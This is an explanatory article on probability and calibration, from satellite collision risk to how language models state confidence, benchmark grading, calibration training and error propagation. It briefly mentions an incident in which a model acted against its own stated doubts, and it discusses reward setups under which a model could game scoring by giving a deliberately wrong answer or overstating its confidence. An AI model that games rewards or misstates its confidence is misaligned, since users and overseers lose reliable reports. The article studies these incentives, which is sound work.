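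Their false confidence theorem generalises this. Let θ be the true value of some continuous quantity, such as the gap between two satellites, and let Bel(A) be the probability that a method gives to a claim A after seeing the data. Suppose the method spreads its belief over the possible values as a smooth curve with a finite peak. Then for any θ, and for any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a false claim A for which:

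P(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p

The outer P is how often this would happen if someone collected the data repeatedly. For example, with α = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the theorem guarantees that some false claim would get a probability of at least 99% in at least 99% of repetitions.

The proof builds such a claim:

1. Find a height η that the peak of the belief curve stays below in at least a share p of repetitions.
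2. Mark out a region B around the true value, so small that its size is α/η.
3. The belief in B can't exceed the height of the curve times the size of the region, which is η × α/η = α.
4. Let A be the claim that the true value lies outside B. Its probability is at least 1 − α, but it is false, because B contains the true value.

For example, suppose a ruler's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and a rod is really 200 mm long. The belief curve then peaks at about 0.4 per mm, so whatever the ruler reads, the method gives at least 99% probability to the false claim that the length differs from 200 mm by more than 0.0125 mm.

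#### The remedy

Balch and colleagues want a method that, over repeated use, gives a false claim a belief of 1 − α or more at most a fraction α of the time. No ordinary probability can guarantee this for every claim, but a confidence region can. A 99% confidence region comes from a method whose regions contain the true value 99% of the time. The operator places 99% confidence in the whole region and none in any claim that excludes part of it. If the region includes both collisions and misses, the operator therefore has no confidence in either outcome.

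One proposal for satellites is to draw an ellipsoid around each of the two predicted positions and manoeuvre whenever the ellipsoids overlap, after allowing for the objects' size. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations contains the true position about 99.9% of the time. Both ellipsoids contain the true positions at least 99.77% of the time, however their errors are related. If the operator always manoeuvres when they overlap, at most 0.23% of encounters can end in a collision. This limit would hold even if every encounter were on a collision course, so the actual rate should be far lower.

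An overlap means only that the data don't rule out a collision. If there is time, the operator can collect more data to shrink the ellipsoids before deciding.

### Objections to the theorem

A Bayesian can object that the proof picks contrived claims. Nobody measuring a rod asks whether its length lies outside a tiny interval around the true value, and nobody could choose that interval without already knowing the true length. Balch and colleagues accept that no one would seek out such a claim, but reply that satellite operators didn't choose the question of whether two satellites will collide either, and it happens to concern a very small region. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a particular probability is misleading, but the calculation of missed collisions does show this for satellites.

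A deeper objection is that a low probability is correct when little is known. Hejduk and colleagues compare the problem to two cars in a large car park. If you know only that both are there, they are probably not next to each other. Likewise, two objects known only to be within the same few kilometres will probably miss each other.

The satellite example supports this under one assumption. If unrelated objects are equally likely to pass through any point near a satellite, the figure of 0.00005 is well calibrated, so about one in 20,000 encounters predicted to be head-on with an error of 1,000 metres ends in a collision. An operator who acts only when the probability reaches 1 in 10,000 will fail to act on every such collision. This is consistent with good calibration, which is measured over all encounters like this, not just those that end in a collision.

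Balch and colleagues concede that a Bayesian could control the rate of collisions by starting from the real frequency with which objects cross each other's paths, but they doubt that anyone can supply that frequency for individual encounters.

Their remedy can also require a great many manoeuvres. In a version that draws one 99% region around the predicted gap, an error of 1,000 metres means treating every predicted miss of less than about 3 km as a possible collision. If the points where objects cross are spread evenly over that area, only about 1 in 90,000 of those warnings would be real.

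#### Working with the distance instead

*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) agrees that the Bayesian figure can mislead, but attributes this to one step of the calculation. The paper simulates two satellites with a combined radius of 2 and a true gap of 1.99, so that they just collide. As the noise increased, the Bayesian calculation gave an increasingly high probability that the satellites would miss each other.

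The error comes from converting a position into a distance. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of two directions adds 2σ² to the squared distance on average, so the measured distance is too large on average. A Bayesian who starts by treating all positions as equally likely adds another 2σ² instead of subtracting it. If the measured distance is 5 and σ is 2.5, correcting for the noise gives a squared distance of 25 − 12.5 = 12.5, or a distance of about 3.5. The Bayesian's average squared distance is 25 + 12.5 = 37.5, or a distance of about 6.1.

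Cunen and colleagues instead use a confidence distribution, which looks like a set of probabilities for the distance but is built so that its intervals contain the true value as often as they should. In that example it gives 22% confidence in a collision, compared with about 5% from the Bayesian calculation. In the simulations, it gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of cases, however noisy the data.

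This confidence is not the chance of a collision, though. Suppose the predicted gap is 100 metres, the error is 1,000 metres and the combined radius is 10 metres. Data this noisy would rarely show two objects so close together if they were going to miss, so the formula gives 99.5% confidence in a collision, even though the objects would nearly always miss.

A related approach drops the probability of collision and estimates the miss distance directly. *Space Oddity?* (2022) reports that the usual collision probability can be badly biased, while estimates of the distance can be highly accurate. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) developed the method using NASA records of 76,225 real encounters. In a simple version with equal errors in each direction, a predicted gap of 50 metres has a 95% interval of about 30 to 70 metres if the error is 10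 metres. If the error is 1,000 metres, the interval runs from 0 to about 2,000 metres, which shows that the data have not ruled out a collision.

An operator still needs a rule for acting on the interval. Elkantassi and colleagues test the assumption that the distance is safe and recommend action only if the data contradict it. They acknowledge that this limits false alarms but can understate the risk when the uncertainty is large.

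### How NASA handles uncertain encounters

Hejduk and colleagues wrote on behalf of the NASA programme that protects the agency's satellites from collisions. They agree that a diluted probability does not guarantee safety, but recommend treating it like any other when deciding whether to manoeuvre. The satellite therefore stays on course when the probability is low, whether the data are good or poor.

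Their main reason is that manoeuvres have risks and drawbacks too. A thruster can stick, and the satellite may collect no scientific data until it returns to its proper orbit. They therefore assume the satellite should stay where it is unless there is evidence for moving it. Besides a high enough probability, they want good tracking data and stable space weather, which affects orbits. They also found that the main proposals for handling diluted probabilities would add considerably to the workload.

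Waiting often resolves the uncertainty. Operators usually discover an encounter about seven days ahead, when the errors are large and the calculated probability of collision is low. As new tracking data arrive, the probability tends to rise to a peak and then fall sharply. If a collision is coming, the probability keeps rising towards 1. But operators may have to decide whether to manoeuvre before the data are good enough to distinguish a collision from a near miss.

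Balch and colleagues call a similar argument "an ill-advised tolerance to blind risk", because it treats an unresolved encounter like one the data have shown to be safe. (Balch's company has developed a commercial algorithm based partly on this research.) They admit that, with current tracking, operators may not be able to prevent collisions reliably while keeping manoeuvres to a reasonable number. NASA's policy is easier to defend as a trade-off between collision risk and the number of manoeuvres than as a judgement that these encounters are safe.

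### When the amount of evidence changes the decision

A system that maximises expected value does not need to know how much evidence lies behind its probability when it makes a single bet at fixed odds with no chance to learn more. It should bet the same way on the tested coin and the bent coin. A system that follows a worst-case rule may treat the two coins differently. In several other decisions, the amount of evidence matters even without such a rule.

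The decision whether to track an encounter again is the clearest case where a single probability is not enough. The 20,000 encounters predicted to be head-on with an error of 1,000 metres each have a collision probability of 0.00005, so manoeuvring every time would prevent about one collision. If better tracking cut the error to 10 metres, only about 20 of the encounters would still reach the threshold of 1 in 10,000, and the real collision would almost certainly be among them. A predicted miss of 47 metres with an error of 10 metres also has a collision probability of 0.00005, but if that is already the best tracking available, the operator would gain nothing by waiting. A system that stored only the probability couldn't tell which encounters to track again.

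The amount of evidence also matters when many decisions depend on the same probability. Suppose a system makes 1,000 even bets of $1 on heads. It breaks even on average with either coin. With the tested coin, the total typically ends up within about $32 of zero. With the bent coin, if every bias is equally likely, the typical gain or loss is about $580, because the same bias affects every bet. A system that could afford to lose $100 might safely accept the bets on the tested coin, but it should toss the bent one a few dozen times before betting.

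## Whether an AI system's confidence matches its accuracy

Acting on a probability works only if it is reasonably accurate. More and more probabilities come from language models, which can answer a question and give a confidence level. Anyone who has enough questions with known answers can check whether a model is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%.

### How to measure calibration

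Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mention a strict definition of calibration that the statistician Philip Dawid gave for weather forecasts in 1982. It requires the forecasts to match the outcomes at every level of confidence, not just on average. For a system that answers questions, this means:

P(the answer is correct, given a stated confidence of q) = q, for every q

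To test a system, you group its answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 15, or 14.5 points. Some testers instead take the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. The result here is 15.4 points. Neither figure shows whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, though every group in this example is overconfident.

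A well-calibrated system can look poorly calibrated when its answers are measured in small groups. In a group of 20 answers at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated system would on average show a gap of about 7 points between its confidence and its accuracy, by chance alone.

The Brier score, which doesn't require putting answers into groups, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. An answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The model in the table scores 0.225.

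A system can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help users find its errors. The model in the table got 69 of its 100 answers right. If the same answers had each been given 69% confidence, the calibration error would be zero, but users couldn't use the confidence levels to decide which answers to check. The Brier score would be 0.214, slightly better than the model's actual score. The best option is to keep the three groups and correct their confidence levels to 55%, 60% and 80%, which lowers the score to 0.20.

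Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration on one kind of question. Suppose a system states 80% confidence in every answer, and half its questions are about geography and half about medicine. If it gets 95% of the geography questions right and 65% of the medical ones, it is right 80% of the time overall and its calibration error is zero. For a doctor who asks it only medical questions, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

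### Where to find a language model's confidence

A language model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, from a percentage it states, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. These measures can differ widely.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before choosing one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is a natural measure of confidence in answer B. Probabilities are harder to interpret in longer answers, because the probability of a single claim is split between different wordings, such as "1931" and "It opened in 1931". They are also harder to interpret when the model reasons before answering. Once it has written "so the answer must be 1931", it gives the next "1931" a probability close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning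 was.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared token probabilities and stated percentages as measures of confidence in a small model they had trained to reason its way to correct answers. The model was right 63% of the time on questions like those in its training. Both measures were far too high, with calibration errors of 36 points for token probabilities and 37 for stated percentages.

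The token probabilities were still better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher token probability about 72% of the time. For stated percentages the figure was 50%, no better than chance. A similar model trained on mathematics did not show this advantage, and the figure for its token probabilities was only 52%.

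#### Semantic entropy

Repeated sampling looks for confidence in a model's consistency. If a model gives incompatible answers to the same factual question, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats this as a sign that it has no stable belief about the answer. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, turns this idea into a number:

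1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "1931" and "It opened in 1931" go together.
3. Let p be the share of answers in each group, and add up −p × ln p over all the groups.

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If seven give 1931, two give 1932 and one gives 1929, it is 0.80. If all ten disagree, it is 2.30. A high value is a sign that the model may be making the answer up.

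Sampling a model's answer to the same question repeatedly detects guesses that vary. Low variation is less informative than high variation, because a model that has learned a false date will repeat it every time. Repeated sampling also takes several times as much computation as a single answer.

A model's stated doubts may also have little effect on what it does, as in the replays of the Claude Mythos 5 incident.

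### How overconfident are current models?

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Testers ask each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer as a percentage, then calculate a calibration error from the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. When the exam first appeared in 2025, models typically had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 points, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

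The encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's results for several models on the exam as of May 2026. The last column below shows each model's error rate, which is also what its calibration error would have been if its stated confidence had been 100% for every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
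| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

Calibration errors have fallen since 2025, but much of the fall comes from models getting more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error of 51 points is barely below the 54 it would get if it claimed certainty on every answer. GPT-5.4 Pro is slightly less accurate but has a much smaller calibration error, so its stated confidence must have been lower.

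By late November 2026, the highest accuracy on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39 points. Models with almost the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration. The second-place model was much better calibrated than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with a calibration error of only 20 points, although their accuracies were 46.5% and 46.4%.

These figures probably exaggerate how overconfident models are in ordinary use. The exam's creators accepted a question only if several leading models got it wrong, or, for multiple-choice questions, if the models did no better than chance. This selects questions that models tend to get wrong, including those where a wrong answer looks obvious, so a model that is well calibrated on everyday questions could look overconfident on the exam. Mistakes in the answer key also make models look more overconfident than they are. An earlier version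 of *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an investigation by FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

#### Ranges that are too narrow

Models can also be overconfident when they give a range for a number. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a test built from questions in Science Olympiad, a school competition. The questions ask for an estimate to the nearest power of ten. One asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is about 10 trillion, or 10¹³.

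In one study, models were asked for ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it about 65% of the time, so they missed about 35 answers in 100 instead of one.

Asking for more certainty hardly helped. On the 500 test questions, GPT-4o-mini gave ranges that contained the truth about as often whichever percentage the researchers asked for. They also worked out ranges from the probabilities that the same model gave to each possible power of ten:

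| Requested confidence | Truth inside the stated range | Truth inside the range from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The token probabilities therefore reflected the model's uncertainty more accurately than the ranges it wrote out, although they also fell short, especially at 99%. They also produced wider ranges. On a score that penalises both width and misses, they did better than the written ranges at 95% and 99% but worse at 90%.

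Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of its own range of plausible answers, so it leaves out the extremes. If that part held 65% of the probability, asking for more confidence could not raise the success rate above 65%. This fits the results, but so does the simpler explanation that the model gives much the same range whatever confidence level the prompt asks for.

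All the commercial models in this test were small, cheap ones that newer models have since replaced. The 65% is still evidence that asking for 99% confidence doesn't guarantee it, but today's best models might perform differently.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses when it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know".

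Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use scores on such benchmarks to compare models and choose training methods, so they can favour guessing without intending to.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. But o4-mini got slightly more answers right, so ranking by accuracy puts it ahead.

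#### The remedy: a penalty for errors

The proposed remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is:

p − L × (1 − p)

Declining to answer scores 0, so answering pays only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the 2026 version.)

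| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | With a penalty of 1 | With a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. A model given the penalty can guess freely when it is low and hold back when it is high. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), one of the researchers, calls this goal "behavioral calibration".

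Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model gets 25 of 100 questions right and 75 wrong, while another gets 22 right and 28 wrong and declines the other 50. Without a penalty, the first wins by 25 points to 22. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the scores are −50 and −6. With a penalty of 3 points, they are −200 and −62, and both models would have scored higher by declining every question. The second model is more cautious than the first, but only 44% of its answers were right, well short of the 75% needed to break even with a 3-point penalty.

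Kalai and colleagues also tested how scoring affects whether developers would adopt a method for reducing false answers. In this method, a model answers each question twice and declines to answer if it judges that the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all made fewer errors with the method but also gave fewer correct answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it, whereas scoring with open rubrics gave developers a reason to adopt it.

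#### Limits of the argument

Penalizing wrong answers rewards good calibration but doesn't produce it. Suppose a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. If it is told that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, it will keep answering and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. It follows the rule correctly but overestimates its own reliability.

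Grading can't be the only cause of false answers, because they start earlier in training. A language model first learns to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this alone leads to errors, even if every statement in the training text is true. Under their simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. This is because birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow a pattern the model can learn.

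The proof uses a weaker measure of calibration than Dawid's. It checks only whether the texts that a model rates as fairly likely have about the right probability in total. A model that is calibrated in this sense might give each of 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday. Those probabilities are reasonable, but if the model states one of the dates as fact, it is almost certainly wrong. This is why the 2026 paper can claim that a model that avoids false statements should be poorly calibrated. This claim means only that the model should stop imitating the text it learned from. The model can still state accurate percentages or say that it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise argues that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

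GPT-5-mini also shows that developers can build a model that often declines to answer, even though the usual tests penalize this and so encourage guessing.

### Training a model to state its confidence accurately

Training for correct answers can damage calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to predict text, but less so after further training with rewards. GPT-4 is long out of date, but Damani and colleagues studied the same effect in 2025 and tried to reverse it.

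They changed the reward. Ordinary training gives a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Theirs also asks for a confidence, q, and subtracts the Brier score:

reward = result − (q − result)²

Here the result is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.24, or 0.36. If it states 100%, the average falls to 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.20. Stating the true probability always gives the highest average reward.

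The reward for correctness has to stay in the formula because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that strategy scores 0, while an answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, scores p² on average. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's actual probability of being right.

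The logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, also rewards honest percentages, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score here, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, so the model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence in it.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. In some questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

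| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond predicting text | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Training with the ordinary reward raised the model's calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 40 points to 46. The trained model answered 53.9% of those questions correctly, so its error would also have been 46 points if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Its 37-point error on questions similar to the training questions likewise matches the error it would have had by always claiming 100% confidence.

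The new reward nearly removed the calibration error on similar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it more than halved the error compared with ordinary training, but the remaining 21 points is still a lot, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. When asked the same question repeatedly, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

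Even on similar questions, the stated confidence was less useful than an error of 3 points suggests. The model's Brier score on those questions was 0.21. If it had given the same answers but stated 62% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.24, so varying its confidence added only a little information.

Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a percentage reduced its error on similar questions only slightly, from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 9 points even without this analysis, so most of the improvement came from the training.

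Briefly training the model on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, before the main training on mathematics, further reduced its calibration error on unfamiliar questions, from 25 points to 18. But its accuracy on those questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, so a developer who looked only at calibration error would have chosen a model that got more answers wrong.

### Conformal prediction

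Conformal prediction leaves the model as it is and corrects its ranges afterwards, using its record on questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues applied it to FermiEval. Suppose you have 99 such questions and want ranges that contain the truth at least 90% of the time:

1. Ask the model for a range for each question.
2. Measure how far the true answer lies outside the range. If it lies inside, the distance is negative and shows how far it is from the nearer end.
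3. Sort the 99 distances from smallest to largest and take the 90th.
4. Extend every new range by that distance at both ends.

If the 90th distance is 2 powers of ten, a range of 10⁴ to 10⁶ becomes 10² to 10⁸. If the model's ranges were already too wide, the 90th distance would be negative and the ranges would shrink.

The guarantee follows from ranking the distances. If the new question is the same sort as the other 99, its distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the extended range contains the answer. This holds regardless of how good the model is or how its errors are spread.

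With n known questions and a target of 1 − α, you take the distance whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A target of 99% therefore needs at least 99 known questions. With 50, the rank would be 51, but there are only 50 distances.

On FermiEval, the corrected ranges contained the true answer almost exactly as often as intended. GPT-4o-mini's score at the 99% level, which penalizes both width and misses, improved from 238 to 109. The ranges were wider but missed the true answer much less.

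#### The assumption it needs

The guarantee requires the known and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the combined questions would have been equally likely. Random draws from one pool meet this condition. FermiEval nearly meets it because its two halves come from the same collection of competition questions.

Real use often breaks the condition that new cases resemble the old ones. A company might correct a model's ranges using last year's sales forecasts, then use it to forecast sales during a recession. The old errors no longer indicate how large the new ones will be, so ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time could do so far less often, and nothing in the calculation would show it. The same problem arises when users start asking harder questions because the model did well on the easy ones.

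The guarantee also holds only on average. If 80% of questions are easy and their ranges always contain the truth, the ranges for the hard 20% could contain it half the time and the overall rate would still be 90%. You can correct each kind of question separately if you have enough known answers for each kind and can tell which kind a new question is.

### What happens when organisations rely on the answers

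Before acting on an AI system's recommendation, an organisation needs to know how reliable the system is on that kind of problem. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, argued that organisations were turning to language models for help with policy and strategy because people find these decisions hard, without knowing how reliable the models were and with little evidence that they were good at such decisions. A much better model would not remove all of the difficulty, because there are too many combinations of options and explanations to examine, and some uncertainties have no known probabilities.

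Pilditch worries more about a feedback loop. Bad recommendations are difficult to recognise when the problem is hard to understand, so users come to trust the system more than they should. They then supervise it less and use it more, other organisations copy them, and people lose practice at making the decisions themselves. If many organisations use similar systems, they may also make the same mistake at once.

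He thinks the important thing is that users know how good the models are at each kind of problem. He doesn't claim that models have to be perfect, and he thinks they could well become better than people at these decisions.

Calibration research since then supports part of this argument. Models often state far more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Training can fix this on familiar questions, but the improvement only partly carries over to unfamiliar ones. An organisation that takes stated confidence at face value could therefore trust a model too much. But calibration tests don't measure how people react to a stated percentage, so they can't show whether trust grows in the way Pilditch describes.

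Stated confidence can help people even when it is too high. Suppose a manager uses the model from the first table in this section and checks every answer given with less than 90% confidence. She checks 50 of the 100 answers and finds 21 of the 31 errors, because the model's less confident answers are wrong more often. Going by the stated confidence, she would expect only two or three errors among the 50 answers she leaves unchecked, but there are 10. If the model had stated 95% confidence in every answer, she would have checked nothing and missed all 31 errors.

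For large strategic decisions, an organisation may never collect enough results to find out how reliable a model is. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each recommendation but is right only 75% of the time, and a ministry follows two of its recommendations a year. After four years, about six of the eight will have turned out well. A model that was right 90% of the time would still get six or fewer right 19% of the time, so the ministry could not confidently tell the two apart. Even this comparison assumes that everyone agrees on which decisions turned out well.

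The ministry can learn faster by asking the model to forecast the many smaller outcomes that each decision depends on, such as whether a supplier will deliver by March or how many people will apply for a grant in its first month. With a few hundred results, it could draw up a table like the first one here, which would show how far to trust the model's forecasts about suppliers and applications. A model that forecasts these well may still be poor at judging whether the policy is a good idea.

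## Ways to keep track of uncertainty during inference

A well-calibrated probability is of little use if the next step discards it. Propagation means calculating how uncertain a result is from the uncertainty of its inputs. The arithmetic is often easy once the input uncertainties are available. Most of the difficulty comes from dependence, which means that two errors or pieces of evidence are linked, so a program can't count them separately.

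### The error formula

Suppose a program computes a result, f, from two measured values, x and y. If σ stands for a standard deviation and the errors are small, the standard first-order formula is:

σ_f² ≈ (∂f/∂x)² σ_x² + (∂f/∂y)² σ_y² + 2 (∂f/∂x)(∂f/∂y) cov(x, y)

Each derivative measures how much f changes when one input changes slightly. The last term accounts for dependence between the two errors, because their covariance is positive when they tend to go in the same direction.

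For a difference, such as the distance between two GPS fixes, the derivatives are 1 and −1, so positive covariance reduces the error. In the walking example, the speed error of 5.7 metres per second, from two positions with 4-metre errors, holds only if those errors are independent:

| Correlation between the two position errors | Error in the speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 5.7 |
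| 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 |

A program that leaves out the covariance term gives 5.7 metres in every row. Shared errors increase the uncertainty of a sum instead of reducing it, so two fully shared errors of 4 metres add up to 8 metres.

The formula also replaces a curve with a straight line, which can be very inaccurate when an input is very uncertain. Suppose a lander's software, like Schiaparelli's, multiplies a radar distance of 4 km by the cosine of the lander's tilt to get an altitude. Its best estimate of the tilt is zero, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The derivative of the cosine is 0 at zero tilt, so the formula gives no error from the tilt. The true altitude in such cases averages about 3.94 km, 60 metres lower than the software's figure, with a standard deviation of about 85 metres.

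#### The Monte Carlo alternative

A Monte Carlo calculation avoids derivatives by running the original calculation many times:

1. Draw a value at random for each uncertain input, so that likely values come up more often.
2. Compute the result from those values.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and look at how the results spread out.

For the lander, sampling gives both the 60-metre shift and the 85-metre spread. The random error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. When Bornholt and colleagues added two normally distributed values this way, 10,000 draws took about a millisecond and gave an average within about 0.1% of the correct value.

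Rare events need far more draws. If a collision has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 draws will contain no collision 37% of the time. Extra draws don't correct a wrong assumption about dependence. If two GPS readings share the same error but a program draws a separate error for each, it will get 5.7 metres per second however many draws it makes.

#### A comparison that returns a probability

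Uncertain&lt;T&gt;, the data type that reduced false reports of running in the walking trial, does Monte Carlo calculations for app developers, few of whom are likely to write them by hand. In the 2013 version, a variable holds a list of samples, and ordinary addition or subtraction works on the whole list. A comparison returns a probability instead of true or false.

Bornholt and colleagues give the example of an app that alerts users when they are within 200 metres of a coffee shop. If the estimated distance is 180 metres with a standard deviation of 20, the comparison "distance less than 200" returns a probability of about 0.84. The developer has to decide how high a probability is enough. If the threshold is 90%, the program can conclude neither that the shop is within 200 metres nor that it is further away.

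That third outcome is awkward when the program has to choose something. In another of their examples, a man with a broken leg wants to go to the nearer of two hospitals but has only uncertain distances to both. The program compares the average distances, which always gives an answer, but that answer is sometimes wrong.

Uncertain&lt;T&gt; treats two quantities as independent unless the developer specifies how they are related. It therefore keeps developers from treating an estimate as a fact, but they can still overlook an error that the two quantities share.

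### Intervals and other bounds

Interval arithmetic stores the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity and works out the lowest and highest possible result. The rule for subtraction is:

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

If two positions taken one second apart are each certain to be within 4 metres of the truth, the speed computed from them is certain to be within 8 metres per second of the truth. This holds however the errors depend on each other, because the bound allows for the worst combination.

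Interval arithmetic often gives much wider bounds than necessary. If x is in [1, 2], then x − x is exactly 0, but interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two copies of x as if they could differ. A Monte Carlo calculation gets 0, because each run subtracts a value from itself. The excess width can build up over a long calculation until the interval is useless. Rewriting a formula so that each variable appears only once removes the problem, but many formulas can't be rewritten this way. The input bounds also have to be guaranteed to contain the true values. A phone's 95% location radius doesn't meet this requirement, because the user is outside it one time in 20.

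#### Bounds on claims

A program can also track bounds on the probability of a claim. *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning* (Buntine, 2013) describes a logic in which each rule has a maximum probability of error. The maximum for a conclusion is the sum of the maximums for the rules used to derive it, so a conclusion derived from ten rules that are each wrong at most 1% of the time is wrong at most 10% of the time.

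This handles the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a million participants, "this person will not win" has an error of one in a million. When a program adds up a million of these errors, the bound for "nobody will win" reaches 1, so the premises give that conclusion no support. Buntine also describes a version without numbers, but warns that it could be unsafe in practice because it can't keep track of error.

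Adding up errors is cheap, but the bound soon becomes uninformative. For 20 claims with a probability of 0.95 each, it has already reached 1. A designer who knows more about the dependence can use a less cautious rule. Bonissone (2013), in *Now that I Have a Good Theory of Uncertainty*, describes RUM, a General Electric system whose applications included assistants for pilots and submarine commanders. It offered five rules for finding the probability that several premises are all true, three of which are easy to interpret:

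| Rule for "a and b" | Premises at 0.9 and 0.8 | Twenty premises at 0.95 | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.70 | 0 | No two premises are ever false together |
| a × b | 0.72 | 0.36 | The premises are independent |
| The smaller of a and b | 0.80 | 0.95 | The premises are false together as often as possible |

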